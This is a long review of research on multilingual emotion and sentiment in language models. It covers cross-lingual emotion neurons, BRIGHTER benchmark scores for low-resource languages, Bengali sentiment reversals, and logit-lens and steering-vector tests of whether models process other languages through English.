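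Zhao, Koehn and colleagues conclude that each language contributes evidence that the others can't replace. But some loss would occur even if the languages were interchangeable, because averaging over seven languages removes less of the language-specific component than averaging over eight. Replacing the missing language with extra recordings from the other seven would help to separate these explanations. The levelling-off at about 50 recordings suggests that more data from the same source would not make up for the loss, but a new source brings new speakers and recording conditions as well as a new language.

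### One collection of recordings per language

The language-specific component may partly reflect how the recordings were made. The recordings for each language come from a single collection. The English and Mandarin collections contain naturally occurring speech, while the Italian one contains simulated emotions. A neuron that responds to an actor's exaggerated anger, but not to a tense voice in a podcast, would therefore appear language-specific.

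The researchers checked for this by comparing the g terms between languages. Whether the speech was acted or natural predicted the similarity of these terms at least as well as how closely the languages were related. They therefore advise attributing the differences in transfer to differences between the collections. The shared fraction could be higher than 0.30 to 0.59 if the recordings were comparable, though selecting neurons by their pooled margins biases this estimate upward.

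The earlier study by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman shows that the choice of collection can matter even within one language. It selected neurons using one of three English collections and switched them off while the model processed another. Switching off an emotion's neurons still tended to impair performance on that emotion most, but the strength of the effect depended on the pair of collections and sometimes on the direction of transfer. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably. The study compared the effects of switching neurons off, not the overlap between the neuron sets, so it gives no Jaccard index within English to compare with the values below 0.10 between languages.

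Speech can also make languages look more alike than they are. An angry speaker is often louder than a sad one, in English as in Urdu, so a neuron that responds to loudness could help a model recognize anger in both languages without representing the emotional meaning of any words. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found many of their emotion neurons in the first layer, which would fit a response to sound. Researchers could test this by giving the same models written transcripts and checking whether the pooled neurons still respond to the same emotions.

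## Reading emotion in low-resource languages

Most evidence on low-resource languages comes from models' answers, not from their hidden states. Models name the emotion in a text much less accurately in Yoruba or Emakhuwa (a language of Mozambique) than in English. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the emotion representation it uses in English. The model may not understand the text, or may recognize the emotion and still answer wrongly, or the labels may be unreliable.

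### How BRIGHTER gathered and labelled its texts

In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. They consider about 15 to 17 of these languages low-resource. Fluent speakers labelled the texts, most of which are not translations.

The sources differ a great deal between languages. The English texts are mainly personal stories from Reddit, the Hausa ones are tweets and news headlines, and the Yoruba ones are all news. The Algerian Arabic texts come from a novel that a native speaker translated from French. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators made up emotional sentences on set topics, and the researchers added a few hundred written by ChatGPT.

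Annotators rated each text from 0 to 3 for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating is above 0.5. A text can have several emotions or none.

This rule is stricter where there are more annotators. Swahili, Yoruba and Emakhuwa texts had three annotators each, so an emotion counts if two of them rate it 1, which gives an average of 0.67. With five annotators, the same two ratings average only 0.4 and the emotion doesn't count. English texts had 5 to 30 annotators, and with 30, at least six have to see the emotion.

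### Scores by language

For each emotion, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of texts in which the model correctly finds the emotion, FP the number in which it finds the emotion wrongly, and FN the number in which it misses it. Macro-F1 is the average over the emotions, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that never finds any emotion scores 0, even if half the texts are neutral.

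Muhammad and colleagues prompted five open models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, with eight worked examples. They also trained five smaller multilingual encoders, such as XLM-R, either on the language itself or only on others, usually from the same family. More than 200 teams then competed on these data and four further datasets, as Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues report in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025). The table gives the best score of each kind:

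| Language | Prompted model | Encoder, other languages | Encoder, same language | Competition, other languages | Competition, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 37.6 | 70.8 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Spanish | 73.3 | 57.4 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| Russian | 77.0 | 70.4 | 83.8 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Marathi | 76.7 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Hausa | 51.9 | 38.5 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
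| Igbo | 37.4 | 18.1 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 40.4 | 31.4 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 21.7 | 27.5 | 38.1 | 38.6 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 11.6 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 46.1 |
| Zulu | 22.0 | 18.2 | – | 39.7 | – |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 12.7 | 21.1 | 21.0 | 32.5 |

The African languages other than Hausa score lowest, but the amount of training text can't be the only reason, since Marathi scores higher than English in every column. Marathi probably does well because its sentences were written to express an emotion and usually express just one. Emotion is harder to identify in news: about half the Swahili test texts are neutral, compared with a tenth of the English ones.

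The encoders score much lower when trained only on other languages, even in English, where the best score falls from 71 to 38. Such a drop therefore does not by itself show that a model represents a language poorly. Most of the top competition systems used large language models, and their scores fell by less than three points in English and less than one in Swahili, but by about ten in Yoruba and Emakhuwa. These comparisons are between different teams' systems, so small differences mean little.

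The models also usually did better when the instructions were in English than when they were in the language of the text, especially for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. The text to classify was the same either way, so part of the shortfall with native-language prompts comes from how the models handle the instructions.

### Results from 2026

Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed newer results for low-resource languages in *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*. They tested Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on nine BRIGHTER languages, combining three answers per text. With prompting alone, Qwen labeled about 97% of Emakhuwa texts and 86% of Zulu texts as having no emotion, although only 46% of the Emakhuwa test texts are neutral. The instruction to report an emotion only when the evidence was compelling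 encouraged this.

The researchers then trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on labelled texts in seven of the languages. Qwen's score rose from 2 to 19 in Emakhuwa and from 14 to 27 in Zulu. The training data contained no Zulu, so the adapters can't have learned much about it, except perhaps through Emakhuwa, a related language. They probably made the model more likely to report emotions it could already detect. Qwen's score in Indonesian, which was also missing from the training data, started at 52 and didn't improve.

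Even so, the adapted Qwen averaged 53 over the nine languages, compared with 63 for the best competition entries, and beat those entries only in Mozambican Portuguese.

In well-resourced languages, newer models classify emotion nearly as well when prompted as models trained for the task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) tested systems including GPT-6 Luna on ten datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The three best prompted systems averaged about one point below encoders trained on each dataset. Giving the instructions in the language of the text changed their results by less than a point. The study includes no low-resource language.

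Prompted models can differ widely in a single low-resource language. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark covering seven languages, GPT-4o scored 61 in Swahili and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36, compared with 76 and 63 in English. GPT-4o did slightly better in Swahili than in Chinese or Japanese. A low score from one model is therefore weak evidence that language models in general can't read emotion in that language.

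### Reversed sentiment in Bengali

A model can also classify the same sentence as positive in one language and negative in another. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, looked for such reversals in 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. They scored each sentence from −1 to 1, based on the classifier's label and confidence, and counted a reversal when one score in a pair was above 0.1 and the other was below −0.1.

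Half the sentences are in Cholito, the colloquial standard form of Bengali, and half in Sadhu, an older literary form. The last two columns give the average difference between the Bengali and English scores:

| Classifier | Reversed pairs | Difference, Cholito | Difference, Sadhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
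| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | 0.38 | 0.46 |

In one reversal, mDistilBERT scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.98 in English and +0.53 in Bengali. mDistilBERT is a compressed model, and Lia and Dipta suggest that compression makes reversals more likely. Tabularis is also compressed but does much better, which they attribute to its training on synthetic multilingual data.

All four classifiers' scores differ more from their English scores on Sadhu than on Cholito. The gap between Bengali and English scores is 57% larger on Sadhu for IndicBERT, but only 8% larger for XLM-T. Lia and Dipta attribute this to a shortage of formal Bengali in training data, which is plausible, but they don't report whether the two sets of sentences are equally emotional or equally hard to translate.

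The study has no human sentiment labels, so its reversal rate also can't be read as an error rate. In another of its examples, IndicBERT scored a factual sentence about what football players call a "killer ball" as positive in English and negative in Bengali. A classifier with no neutral class must label such sentences positive or negative, while one that labels most sentences neutral will produce few reversals. This could explain why XLM-T has fewer reversals than Tabularis despite larger average differences.

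### What could cause a low score

Tokenizers split words into more pieces in languages that are rarer in their training data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports about 1.1 tokens per word in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 3.0 in Yoruba. *The Token Tax* (2025) found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word, but notes that these languages also have less training text.

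Comparing texts within one language avoids much of this problem. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with dates. In Hausa, accuracy on a task about how events relate in time fell as the tokenizer split dates into more pieces (correlation −0.58), but in English it did not (0.06). An emotion study could do the same with emotion words. A more direct test is to retrain a model with a different tokenizer, as *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) did for languages including Hausa and Amharic.

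**Poor understanding.** If a model doesn't understand the text, it should do better on a translation into a language it knows well. BRIGHTER allows this comparison because its Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, and the two sets have the same annotator reliability. The best prompted score is 40 in Portuguese and 20 in Emakhuwa. Differences in topic or annotators can hardly explain this gap, though some emotion may have been lost in translation. The remaining explanations are fragmented words, poor understanding, a shifted threshold and failure to report the emotion. Researchers could test understanding separately by asking the model factual questions about the same texts.

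Like the shifted sentiment probe described earlier, a model may rank texts correctly but put them on the wrong side of its threshold. Ranking measures such as the AUC would reveal this. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (Borisov, 2026) used such measures for encoders covering 23 languages, including Swahili, but its human-labelled tests were only in English, Arabic and Spanish.

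A threshold problem could explain some of the competition results. A RoBERTa encoder trained on Yoruba scored 9, while a baseline that ignores the text and always gives the majority answer scored 17. A model can score that low if it almost never predicts an emotion.

The Bengali reversals look different from a uniform shift, which would push them all in one direction. If mDistilBERT's reversals all went the same way and changed the score by 1 on average, they alone would create a mean difference of about 0.29 between the languages. The actual difference is 0.07, so there are probably many reversals in each direction, unless the other pairs offset them.

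To test whether a model represents emotion that its answers leave out, researchers can compare a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers on the same texts. Zhang and Zhong did this in English. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was right 72% of the time and the model's answers 51%. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. Part of the gap may come from the labels, which a larger Qwen model produced, because the probe could learn that model's labeling patterns from the training data and the prompted model could not. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) also compares models' answers with probes, again on English text.

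No published study appears to make this comparison for emotion in a low-resource language. The gap could be larger there if a large model handles Yoruba about as well as a small one handles English. The nearest evidence is from *Concept Direction Reliability*, which trained sentiment probes in English, Hausa and Yoruba, all of which did better than chance. In Yoruba, a probe on Gemma 4 E2B reached 63% using the last token's hidden state and 69% using the average over tokens (chance is 50%).

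The directions themselves were much less reliable. Yoruba directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine with each other of only 0.10 using the last token and 0.32 using the average. By the noise formula used earlier for valence axes, a Yoruba direction estimated from half the data would have a measured cosine with English of at most 0.32 for the last token and 0.56 for the average, even if the true directions were identical. A low cosine between Yoruba and English would therefore not show that their sentiment representations differ.

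If people disagree about the emotion in a text, no model can match the labels reliably. Muhammad and colleagues split the annotators into random halves and measured how often the two halves gave the same rating. The halves agreed more than 60% of the time in every language, a level the researchers consider reliable. But when an emotion is rare, the halves can often agree by chance. If each half independently marked fear in a random 10% of texts, they would agree on 82% of them, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

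A better ceiling would be one annotator's F1 against the other annotators' labels. The researchers have released the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate it for each language.

### Comparing each language with its best system

With no human ceiling available, the best trained system can serve as a rough substitute. The next table shows the best prompted score divided by the best competition score in the same language. The last column gives the same ratio after subtracting the majority baseline from both scores, because a system can reach that baseline without reading the text. For English, the competition paper gives two values for this baseline, 36.7 and 44.9.

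| Language | Prompted model | Best trained system | Prompted as share of best | Share after subtracting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 82.3 | 80% | 63% or 55% |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 38.6 | 86% | 74% |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 46.1 | 60% | 37% |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 40.4 | 54.8 | 74% | 63% |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 32.5 | 63% | 25% |

The prompted score in Swahili is only about half the English one, but as a share of the best trained system's score in the same language, it is slightly higher than in English. The same adjustment narrows the gap between Yoruba and English but doesn't close it, raising Yoruba from 42% of the English figure to about three-quarters. Subtracting the baseline widens the Yoruba gap again, but not the Swahili one.

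The best trained systems are also built on language models that may understand Swahili poorly, which would lower their scores as well as the prompted score. Low scores on Swahili therefore don't establish that the texts are harder or their labels worse. BRIGHTER has some texts in both Portuguese and Emakhuwa, and these show how large the effect of language can be. The best trained system scores 54.8 on the Portuguese versions and 32.5 on the Emakhuwa translations, so most of that drop must come from the language rather than from harder texts or less reliable labels.

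## Whether emotion is processed through English

Models name emotions less accurately in languages with little training text. This may be because the models' middle layers convert every language into a form built around English, and do this badly for languages such as Yoruba and Emakhuwa. Researchers have debated this idea, called the latent English hypothesis, since 2024, but most of the evidence concerns ordinary words such as "flower" and "water". Only one of the main experiments measures sentiment, and most of its effects are small.

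### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

A language model normally chooses its next word from the hidden state of the last layer. For every token t in its vocabulary, the model has a vector u(t), and it computes

score(t) = u(t) · h

where h is the hidden state at the end of the text so far. It then turns the scores into probabilities, so that the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. The technical name for such a score is a logit.

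The logit lens applies the same calculation to a middle layer. This needs no extra training, because hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer. The lens shows the words to which the model would assign the highest probability if that layer were the last.

The lens shows only the part of a hidden state that affects its scores for the next word. A component perpendicular to the word vectors doesn't change these scores, so the lens can't detect it, even if later layers depend on it.

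### Llama 2's detour through English

The debate began when Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model repeats a Chinese word or fills a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and tracked both versions through the layers. They ran the same tests with German, French and Russian words.

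For "fleur", the last layer correctly favours the Chinese word for flower. The layers before it favour the English word "flower", although neither the French word nor its Chinese translation is English. When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translates into Chinese, it goes through three stages:

- In layers 1–40, nearly all tokens are about equally likely.
- In layers 41–70, the English version of the answer leads.
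- In layers 71–80, the Chinese version takes over.

Wendler and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might translate the input into English, find the answer as an English word and translate it back. Or it might work with concepts that are not words in any language, but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They favour the second, because little of the hidden state aligns with any output words during the English stage. On a scale where a typical word vector would score 100%, the hidden state's alignment with the word vectors is about 20% until layer 70 and rises to about 30% as Chinese replaces English. The rest of the hidden state can hold other information, such as the context and the language to write in.

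If the model translates into English, it has to fit sadness expressed in Hindi into an English word such as "sad" or "grief". If it works with concepts instead, Hindi and English could share a concept of sadness, though English usage may have shaped that concept more than Hindi usage has.

The lens may also make a neutral concept look English. Suppose c is a direction for the concept of a flower that belongs to no language. The word "flower" appears far more often in the training data than its Chinese counterpart, so the English word vector might have a component of 2 along c and the Chinese one a component of only 1. A hidden state of 3c then gives the English word a score of 6 and the Chinese word a score of 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the lens would make the English word e³, or about 20, times as likely as the Chinese one.

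Tokenization can have a similar effect. The lens can show only single tokens, so a word split into several tokens can never appear in full. When Wendler and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word, Chinese rose at the same time as English, while for the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The researchers suggest that splitting words forces the model through an English-leaning space. But the lens may also be worse at detecting multi-token words.

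English readings from a model trained mostly on English could therefore come from either a language-neutral space or an English-centred one. Changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the output can provide stronger evidence.

### Steering Spanish and Chinese text with "Good" and "Bad"

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports such an intervention for sentiment. It proposes that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whether they are sentences in different languages, arithmetic expressions, code, images or sounds. Researchers can then interpret this shared space through words in the model's main training language.

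The sentiment experiment used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and had four steps:

1. Run the words "Good" and "Bad" through the model, take their hidden states at layer 17 and subtract one from the other.
2. Multiply the difference by 5 and add it at layer 17, at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text.
3. Let the model continue the text. There were 1,000 openings in each language, with the Chinese ones taken from Amazon reviews.
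4. Score each continuation for sentiment, fluency and relevance to the opening, using other trained models.

The researchers repeated this with "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish text, and with their Chinese equivalents for Chinese text. Llama tends to switch to English, so each prompt began with an instruction that all the following text was in Spanish or Chinese. The table gives the average sentiment over ten runs and the standard deviation between them. Higher sentiment values are more positive. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger Llama model predicts the text, so lower values mean more fluent writing.

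| Text | Steering | Words used | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | None | – | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 7.35 |
| Spanish | Negative | Spanish | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 10.54 |
| Spanish | Negative | English | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 8.75 |
| Spanish | Positive | Spanish | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 7.98 |
| Spanish | Positive | English | 0.159 ± 0.026 | 7.35 |
| Chinese | None | – | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 11.06 |
| Chinese | Negative | Chinese | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 10.78 |
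| Chinese | Negative | English | 0.161 ± 0.029 | 11.36 |
| Chinese | Positive | Chinese | 0.153 ± 0.034 | 11.12 |
| Chinese | Positive | English | 0.179 ± 0.032 | 10.90 |

The researchers conclude that steering with English words works about as well as steering with words in the language of the text, with little damage to fluency or relevance. Relevance stayed nearly constant, at 0.84 to 0.86 in Spanish and 0.86 to 0.87 in Chinese. English words also disturbed the fluency of Spanish text less than Spanish words did.

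The effects on sentiment are much less convincing. The English vector always moved sentiment in the intended direction, but by no more than 0.017. With ten runs and these standard deviations, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so none of the four English shifts is reliable by itself. Comparing positive with negative steering gives a clearer result. With the English vector, the gap between them is 0.020 in Spanish and 0.018 in Chinese, and the average of these two gaps is about twice its standard error, so English probably has a small effect.

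The vectors from the text's own language were no better overall. In Spanish, the Spanish words produced a gap of 0.050, more than twice the gap from the English words. In Chinese, the Chinese words produced a gap of only 0.001, because both directions made the text slightly more negative.

In Llama 2, steering with English words lowered the sentiment of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while steering with Spanish words left it at 0.143. Steering Chinese text towards positive sentiment raised the average perplexity to 546 with Chinese words, compared with 14 with English words. The standard deviation with Chinese words was 1,544, so at least one run must have produced near-nonsense.

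One pair of words is a poor basis for a sentiment vector in any language. "Bueno" can also mean "well" at the start of a Spanish sentence. The experiment also had no random vectors for comparison. The other interventions in the paper had much larger effects. For example, steering with English number words made Llama change a number in a sum and correct for the change in over 90% of cases. The general claim that English can influence other kinds of processing is therefore better supported than the claim about sentiment.

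Steering with English vectors, like the transplants of English hidden states described earlier, can't show whether the space is neutral or English-centred, however large the effect. To find out, Wu, Yu and colleagues would have needed to steer Chinese text with Spanish words as well as English ones and compare the results. The same limitation applies to any experiment that transfers only English vectors, including vectors built from English lexicons.

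### English vectors against target-language vectors

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues for the English-centred hypothesis. Schut and colleagues had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, whereas Wendler and colleagues looked at single words.

The first test used the logit lens. Each model wrote 720 sentences, and GPT-4o judged whether the English equivalent of each word, or a close synonym, appeared among the words the lens decoded. In Mandarin, one appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, words such as "and" or "the" seldom appeared in English first.

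These percentages have no baseline from a third language. If French equivalents also turned up often while a model was writing Dutch, the English figures would be weaker evidence that the model processes emotion through English. The lens also picks up words with no apparent role in the output. While Llama was writing a Dutch sentence about shopping and chatting with friends, the decoded words included Dutch obscenities.

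Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards 72 target words. For each word and language, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences containing the word, and native speakers corrected them. They computed a topic vector by taking the average hidden state of these sentences and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. For the target word "good", for example, the contrasting sentences contained "bad". They used a second vector to push the model towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into repetition.

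English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The paper shows this in a bar chart without giving the values. The researchers argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well.

This experiment contains almost nothing about emotion. "Happy" is the only target word that names an emotion, and "good", "bad" and "beautiful" are evaluative. The study gives no separate results for these words. Its measure of success also does not capture emotional tone, since a sentence saying someone is not happy still contains the word "happy".

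The argument also requires the estimated vectors to be equally accurate in every language. Suppose all languages share one direction for happiness, and the English estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with it, while the noisier Dutch estimate has a cosine of 0.85. If both vectors have length 1, adding the English one moves the representation of Dutch text 0.95 units along the shared direction, and adding the Dutch one moves it only 0.85. The English vector would then have a larger effect on Dutch text than the Dutch vector, even if the representation space favored neither language.

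In this example, the English and Dutch estimates would have a cosine of 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, if their errors were unrelated. The study found a cosine of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. Adding a language vector made the topic vectors more similar, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference between them. But as with the valence axes, correcting for noise would require repeated estimates within each language, which the study doesn't report.

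One reason to expect cleaner English vectors is that English target words are split into fewer tokens. In Llama, they average 1.39 tokens, compared with 1.80 in Mandarin and just over 2 in Dutch, French and German. In Mixtral, the averages are 1.31 for English and 3.52 for Mandarin. Grammar also makes the signal from ten French sentences less consistent than the signal from ten English ones. The English sentences always use "happy", while the French ones use at least seven forms, including "content", "contente", "heureux" and "joyeuse".

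Another experiment in the study suggests that the models represent content separately from language. The researchers blended hidden states from questions about capital cities in two languages, varying the proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models answered in English more often than in other languages, which might reflect an English-centred representation space but could also come from a bias toward English output that develops in the last layers.

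### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows the expected results of four experiments if a model's representations are neutral, English-centred or separate. These predictions assume that the model's training text is mostly English and that the vectors from all languages are equally well estimated.

| Experiment | Neutral | English-centred | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on middle layers | English words, if the lens favours them | English words | Words of the input language |
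| Steering Hindi with vectors from English, Spanish and Swahili | All work about equally well | English works best | None works |
| Steering English with the average of non-English vectors | Beats the English vector | At best equals the English vector | Doesn't work |
| Steering English with what remains of its vector after removing the part shared with other languages | Little effect | Little effect | Nearly the full effect |

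An average of non-English vectors should work fairly well even in an English-centred space, because averaging cancels much of the language-specific part, as it did for the pooled emotion neurons. Let s be the direction that produces the desired effect in all languages, and let a be the cosine between s and each non-English vector. If what remains of each vector is unrelated to the others, the average of n vectors has a cosine with s of

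a / √(a² + (1 − a²) / n)

For a = 0.8 and n = 5, this is 0.95.

In an English-centred space, s is the English direction, so a good English vector has a cosine of nearly 1 with s. The non-English average, at 0.95, should do slightly worse. In a neutral space, the English vector has a cosine of 0.8 with s, like the vector for any other language, and the average should do clearly better than the English vector. If the average did only about as well as the English vector, the result would be hard to interpret.

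### A test with irony, sarcasm and metaphor

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2026) made the last two comparisons in the table, but for figures of speech instead of emotions. Liu, Zhan and colleagues steered four models towards idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, though they had no sarcasm data for Spanish or German. Irony and sarcasm are the closest of these to emotion because both convey an attitude, and sarcasm expresses criticism or mockery.

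For each language and figure of speech, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over up to 500 figurative examples and over an equal number of literal image captions, then subtracted the literal average from the figurative one. They scaled the resulting vectors to the same length and, in separate runs, added them to its hidden states while it read a new literal caption with an instruction to continue the sentence. Another language model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. A person who checked 800 English and Chinese outputs agreed with the judging model's labels 93.5% of the time.

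Steering vectors transferred between languages in most cases. Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech, source language and target language, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and six had a significant decrease.

English is the most informative target because the vectors from the other languages were computed without English data. The next table gives the percentage of English outputs with the intended figure of speech, averaged over the four figures. "One at a time" means the researchers steered with each foreign vector separately and averaged the results. "Averaged" means they steered with the average of the foreign vectors. "English remainder" is the English vector without its component along that average, rescaled to full length.

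| Model | Unsteered | English vector | Foreign vectors, one at a time | Foreign vectors, averaged | English remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.6 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 31.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 15.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19.8 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 18.4 |

The averaged foreign vector outperforms the English one in all four models, by six to eight points in the two Qwen models and by less than two in the others. In three models, single foreign vectors also do better on average than the English vector. A neutral space would produce this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that other languages have only weakened copies of an English direction. For example, Bengali vectors in Qwen3-8B raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, although vectors from other languages had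 no positive effect on Bengali text.

The English remainder has almost no effect, which counts against separate representations but fits both of the other hypotheses. The Spanish remainder also has little effect, leaving the rate slightly below the unsteered rate in all four models.

Chinese and Italian seem to have language-specific components that influence the output. In Qwen3-8B, the Chinese remainder raised the rate from 14.7% to 24.2%, and the Italian remainder raised it from 7.6% to 19.5%. Some of this effect may come from a shared direction, because an average of a few noisy vectors captures that direction only partly, and subtracting the average leaves some of it in the remainder.

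Differences in data quality could explain the English result. The figurative examples come from different collections in each language, and a poor English collection would have given Liu and colleagues a poor English vector. The objection to Schut and colleagues' result is the opposite, that their English vectors may have been unusually good. Neither study matched the reliability of the vectors between languages.

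The shared direction may also contain more than the intended figure of speech. Metaphors and image captions differ in genre and vocabulary as well as in figurativeness, probably in similar ways in every language. In a test on English and Chinese, vectors averaged from other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one. When the researchers replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative collections, the average gains remained positive in both models they tested.

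The results are weak evidence about irony and even weaker evidence about sarcasm. Transfer between languages raised the rate of metaphor by 17.2 points, idiom by 5.6, irony by 5.1 and sarcasm by 1.0, so the averages in the table mostly reflect metaphor. In Qwen3-8B, the English vector raised metaphor in English from 35.2% to 64.8% and irony from 0.2% to 2.8%, while sarcasm stayed at 0.4%. A model might have a shared representation of sarcasm, but the experiment couldn't detect it if the model hardly ever writes sarcastically after a caption such as "a woman talks on the phone".

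### How the training mix changes the middle language

If the middle layers lean towards English because of the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should lean towards another language. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. The middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 favoured English words when processing Chinese text, while those of Baichuan-2, whose main training language is Chinese, favoured Chinese words when processing English text.

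BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear intermediate language, and the lens mostly returned symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's hidden states for English sentences were still closer to those for their Chinese translations than to those for unrelated Chinese sentences, especially in the middle layers. A model can therefore have a partly shared space that the lens can't decode into any language. The English words that the lens finds in Llama may be a by-product of its training mix, and the sharing doesn't seem to depend on them.

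Schut and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they tested. Aya, trained on 23 languages, had the lowest share of English words in the lens, and Gemma, officially trained only on English, had the highest. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and relied less on English.

"English-centred" is therefore too narrow a name for the hypothesis. A more general version is that the middle layers are organized around whichever language dominates training. Under this version, emotion experiments are harder to interpret when a model's training set is mixed or unpublished. For example, researchers could not get a working valence axis from Qwen3-4B using translated stories and attributed this to English bias, but other Qwen models may use Chinese as a second anchor language.

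### Language information in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, published in October 2026, Martins and Dunn dispute the division, often made in accounts of latent English, between language-specific layers at both ends of a model and language-neutral layers in the middle. They examined all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B using 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions. They averaged the hidden states for each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. At the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. The Spanish and Portuguese clusters overlapped slightly more in the middle but remained distinct. In a further experiment with more than 200 languages, a classifier identified the language of a text well from any layer.

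This may seem to contradict the finding that translations have similar hidden states in the middle layers, but both can be true. Suppose each hidden state consists of a language component of length 2 and a content component of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The cosines between sentences would then be:

| Pair of sentences | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence and its Chinese translation | 1 | 0.2 |
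| English sentence and an unrelated Chinese sentence | 0 | 0 |
| English sentence and an unrelated English sentence | 4 | 0.8 |

An English sentence is more similar to its Chinese translation than to an unrelated Chinese sentence, as in the Semantic Hub experiments. But it is far closer to other English sentences than to its translation, as Martins and Dunn found, even though the content component is identical in both languages.

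Their result is therefore compatible with a shared emotion direction, but it rules out the idea that this model converts all languages into the same English state and discards the original. It also means that the language offsets described earlier can distort comparisons at any layer, including the middle ones.

The study also looked at 70 strings that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese. From the fourth layer on, the model tended to place them closer to Spanish. So the model may pull its representations of a language towards those of a close relative, and not only towards those of English. If this also happens with emotion, the model's representation of sadness in Portuguese might resemble the Spanish one more than the English one, and comparisons with English alone would miss this.

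### From nouns to emotions

None of these studies applied the logit lens to emotional text to see how the model represents the emotion. The direct evidence is the "Good" and "Bad" experiment, which covers two languages and two Llama models, and a few evaluative words among Schut and colleagues' 72 targets. This is far too little to settle whether models process sadness in Hindi text through an English-centred stage.

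Results for nouns may not carry over to emotion. The lens finds "flower" in the middle layers because a word for flower comes next. Partway through a sad story, the next word might be "the", and the sadness could be in a part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't detect. Asking the model to name the emotion would make it detectable, but the lens would then be measuring how the model prepares an answer, which it may do in English for other reasons.

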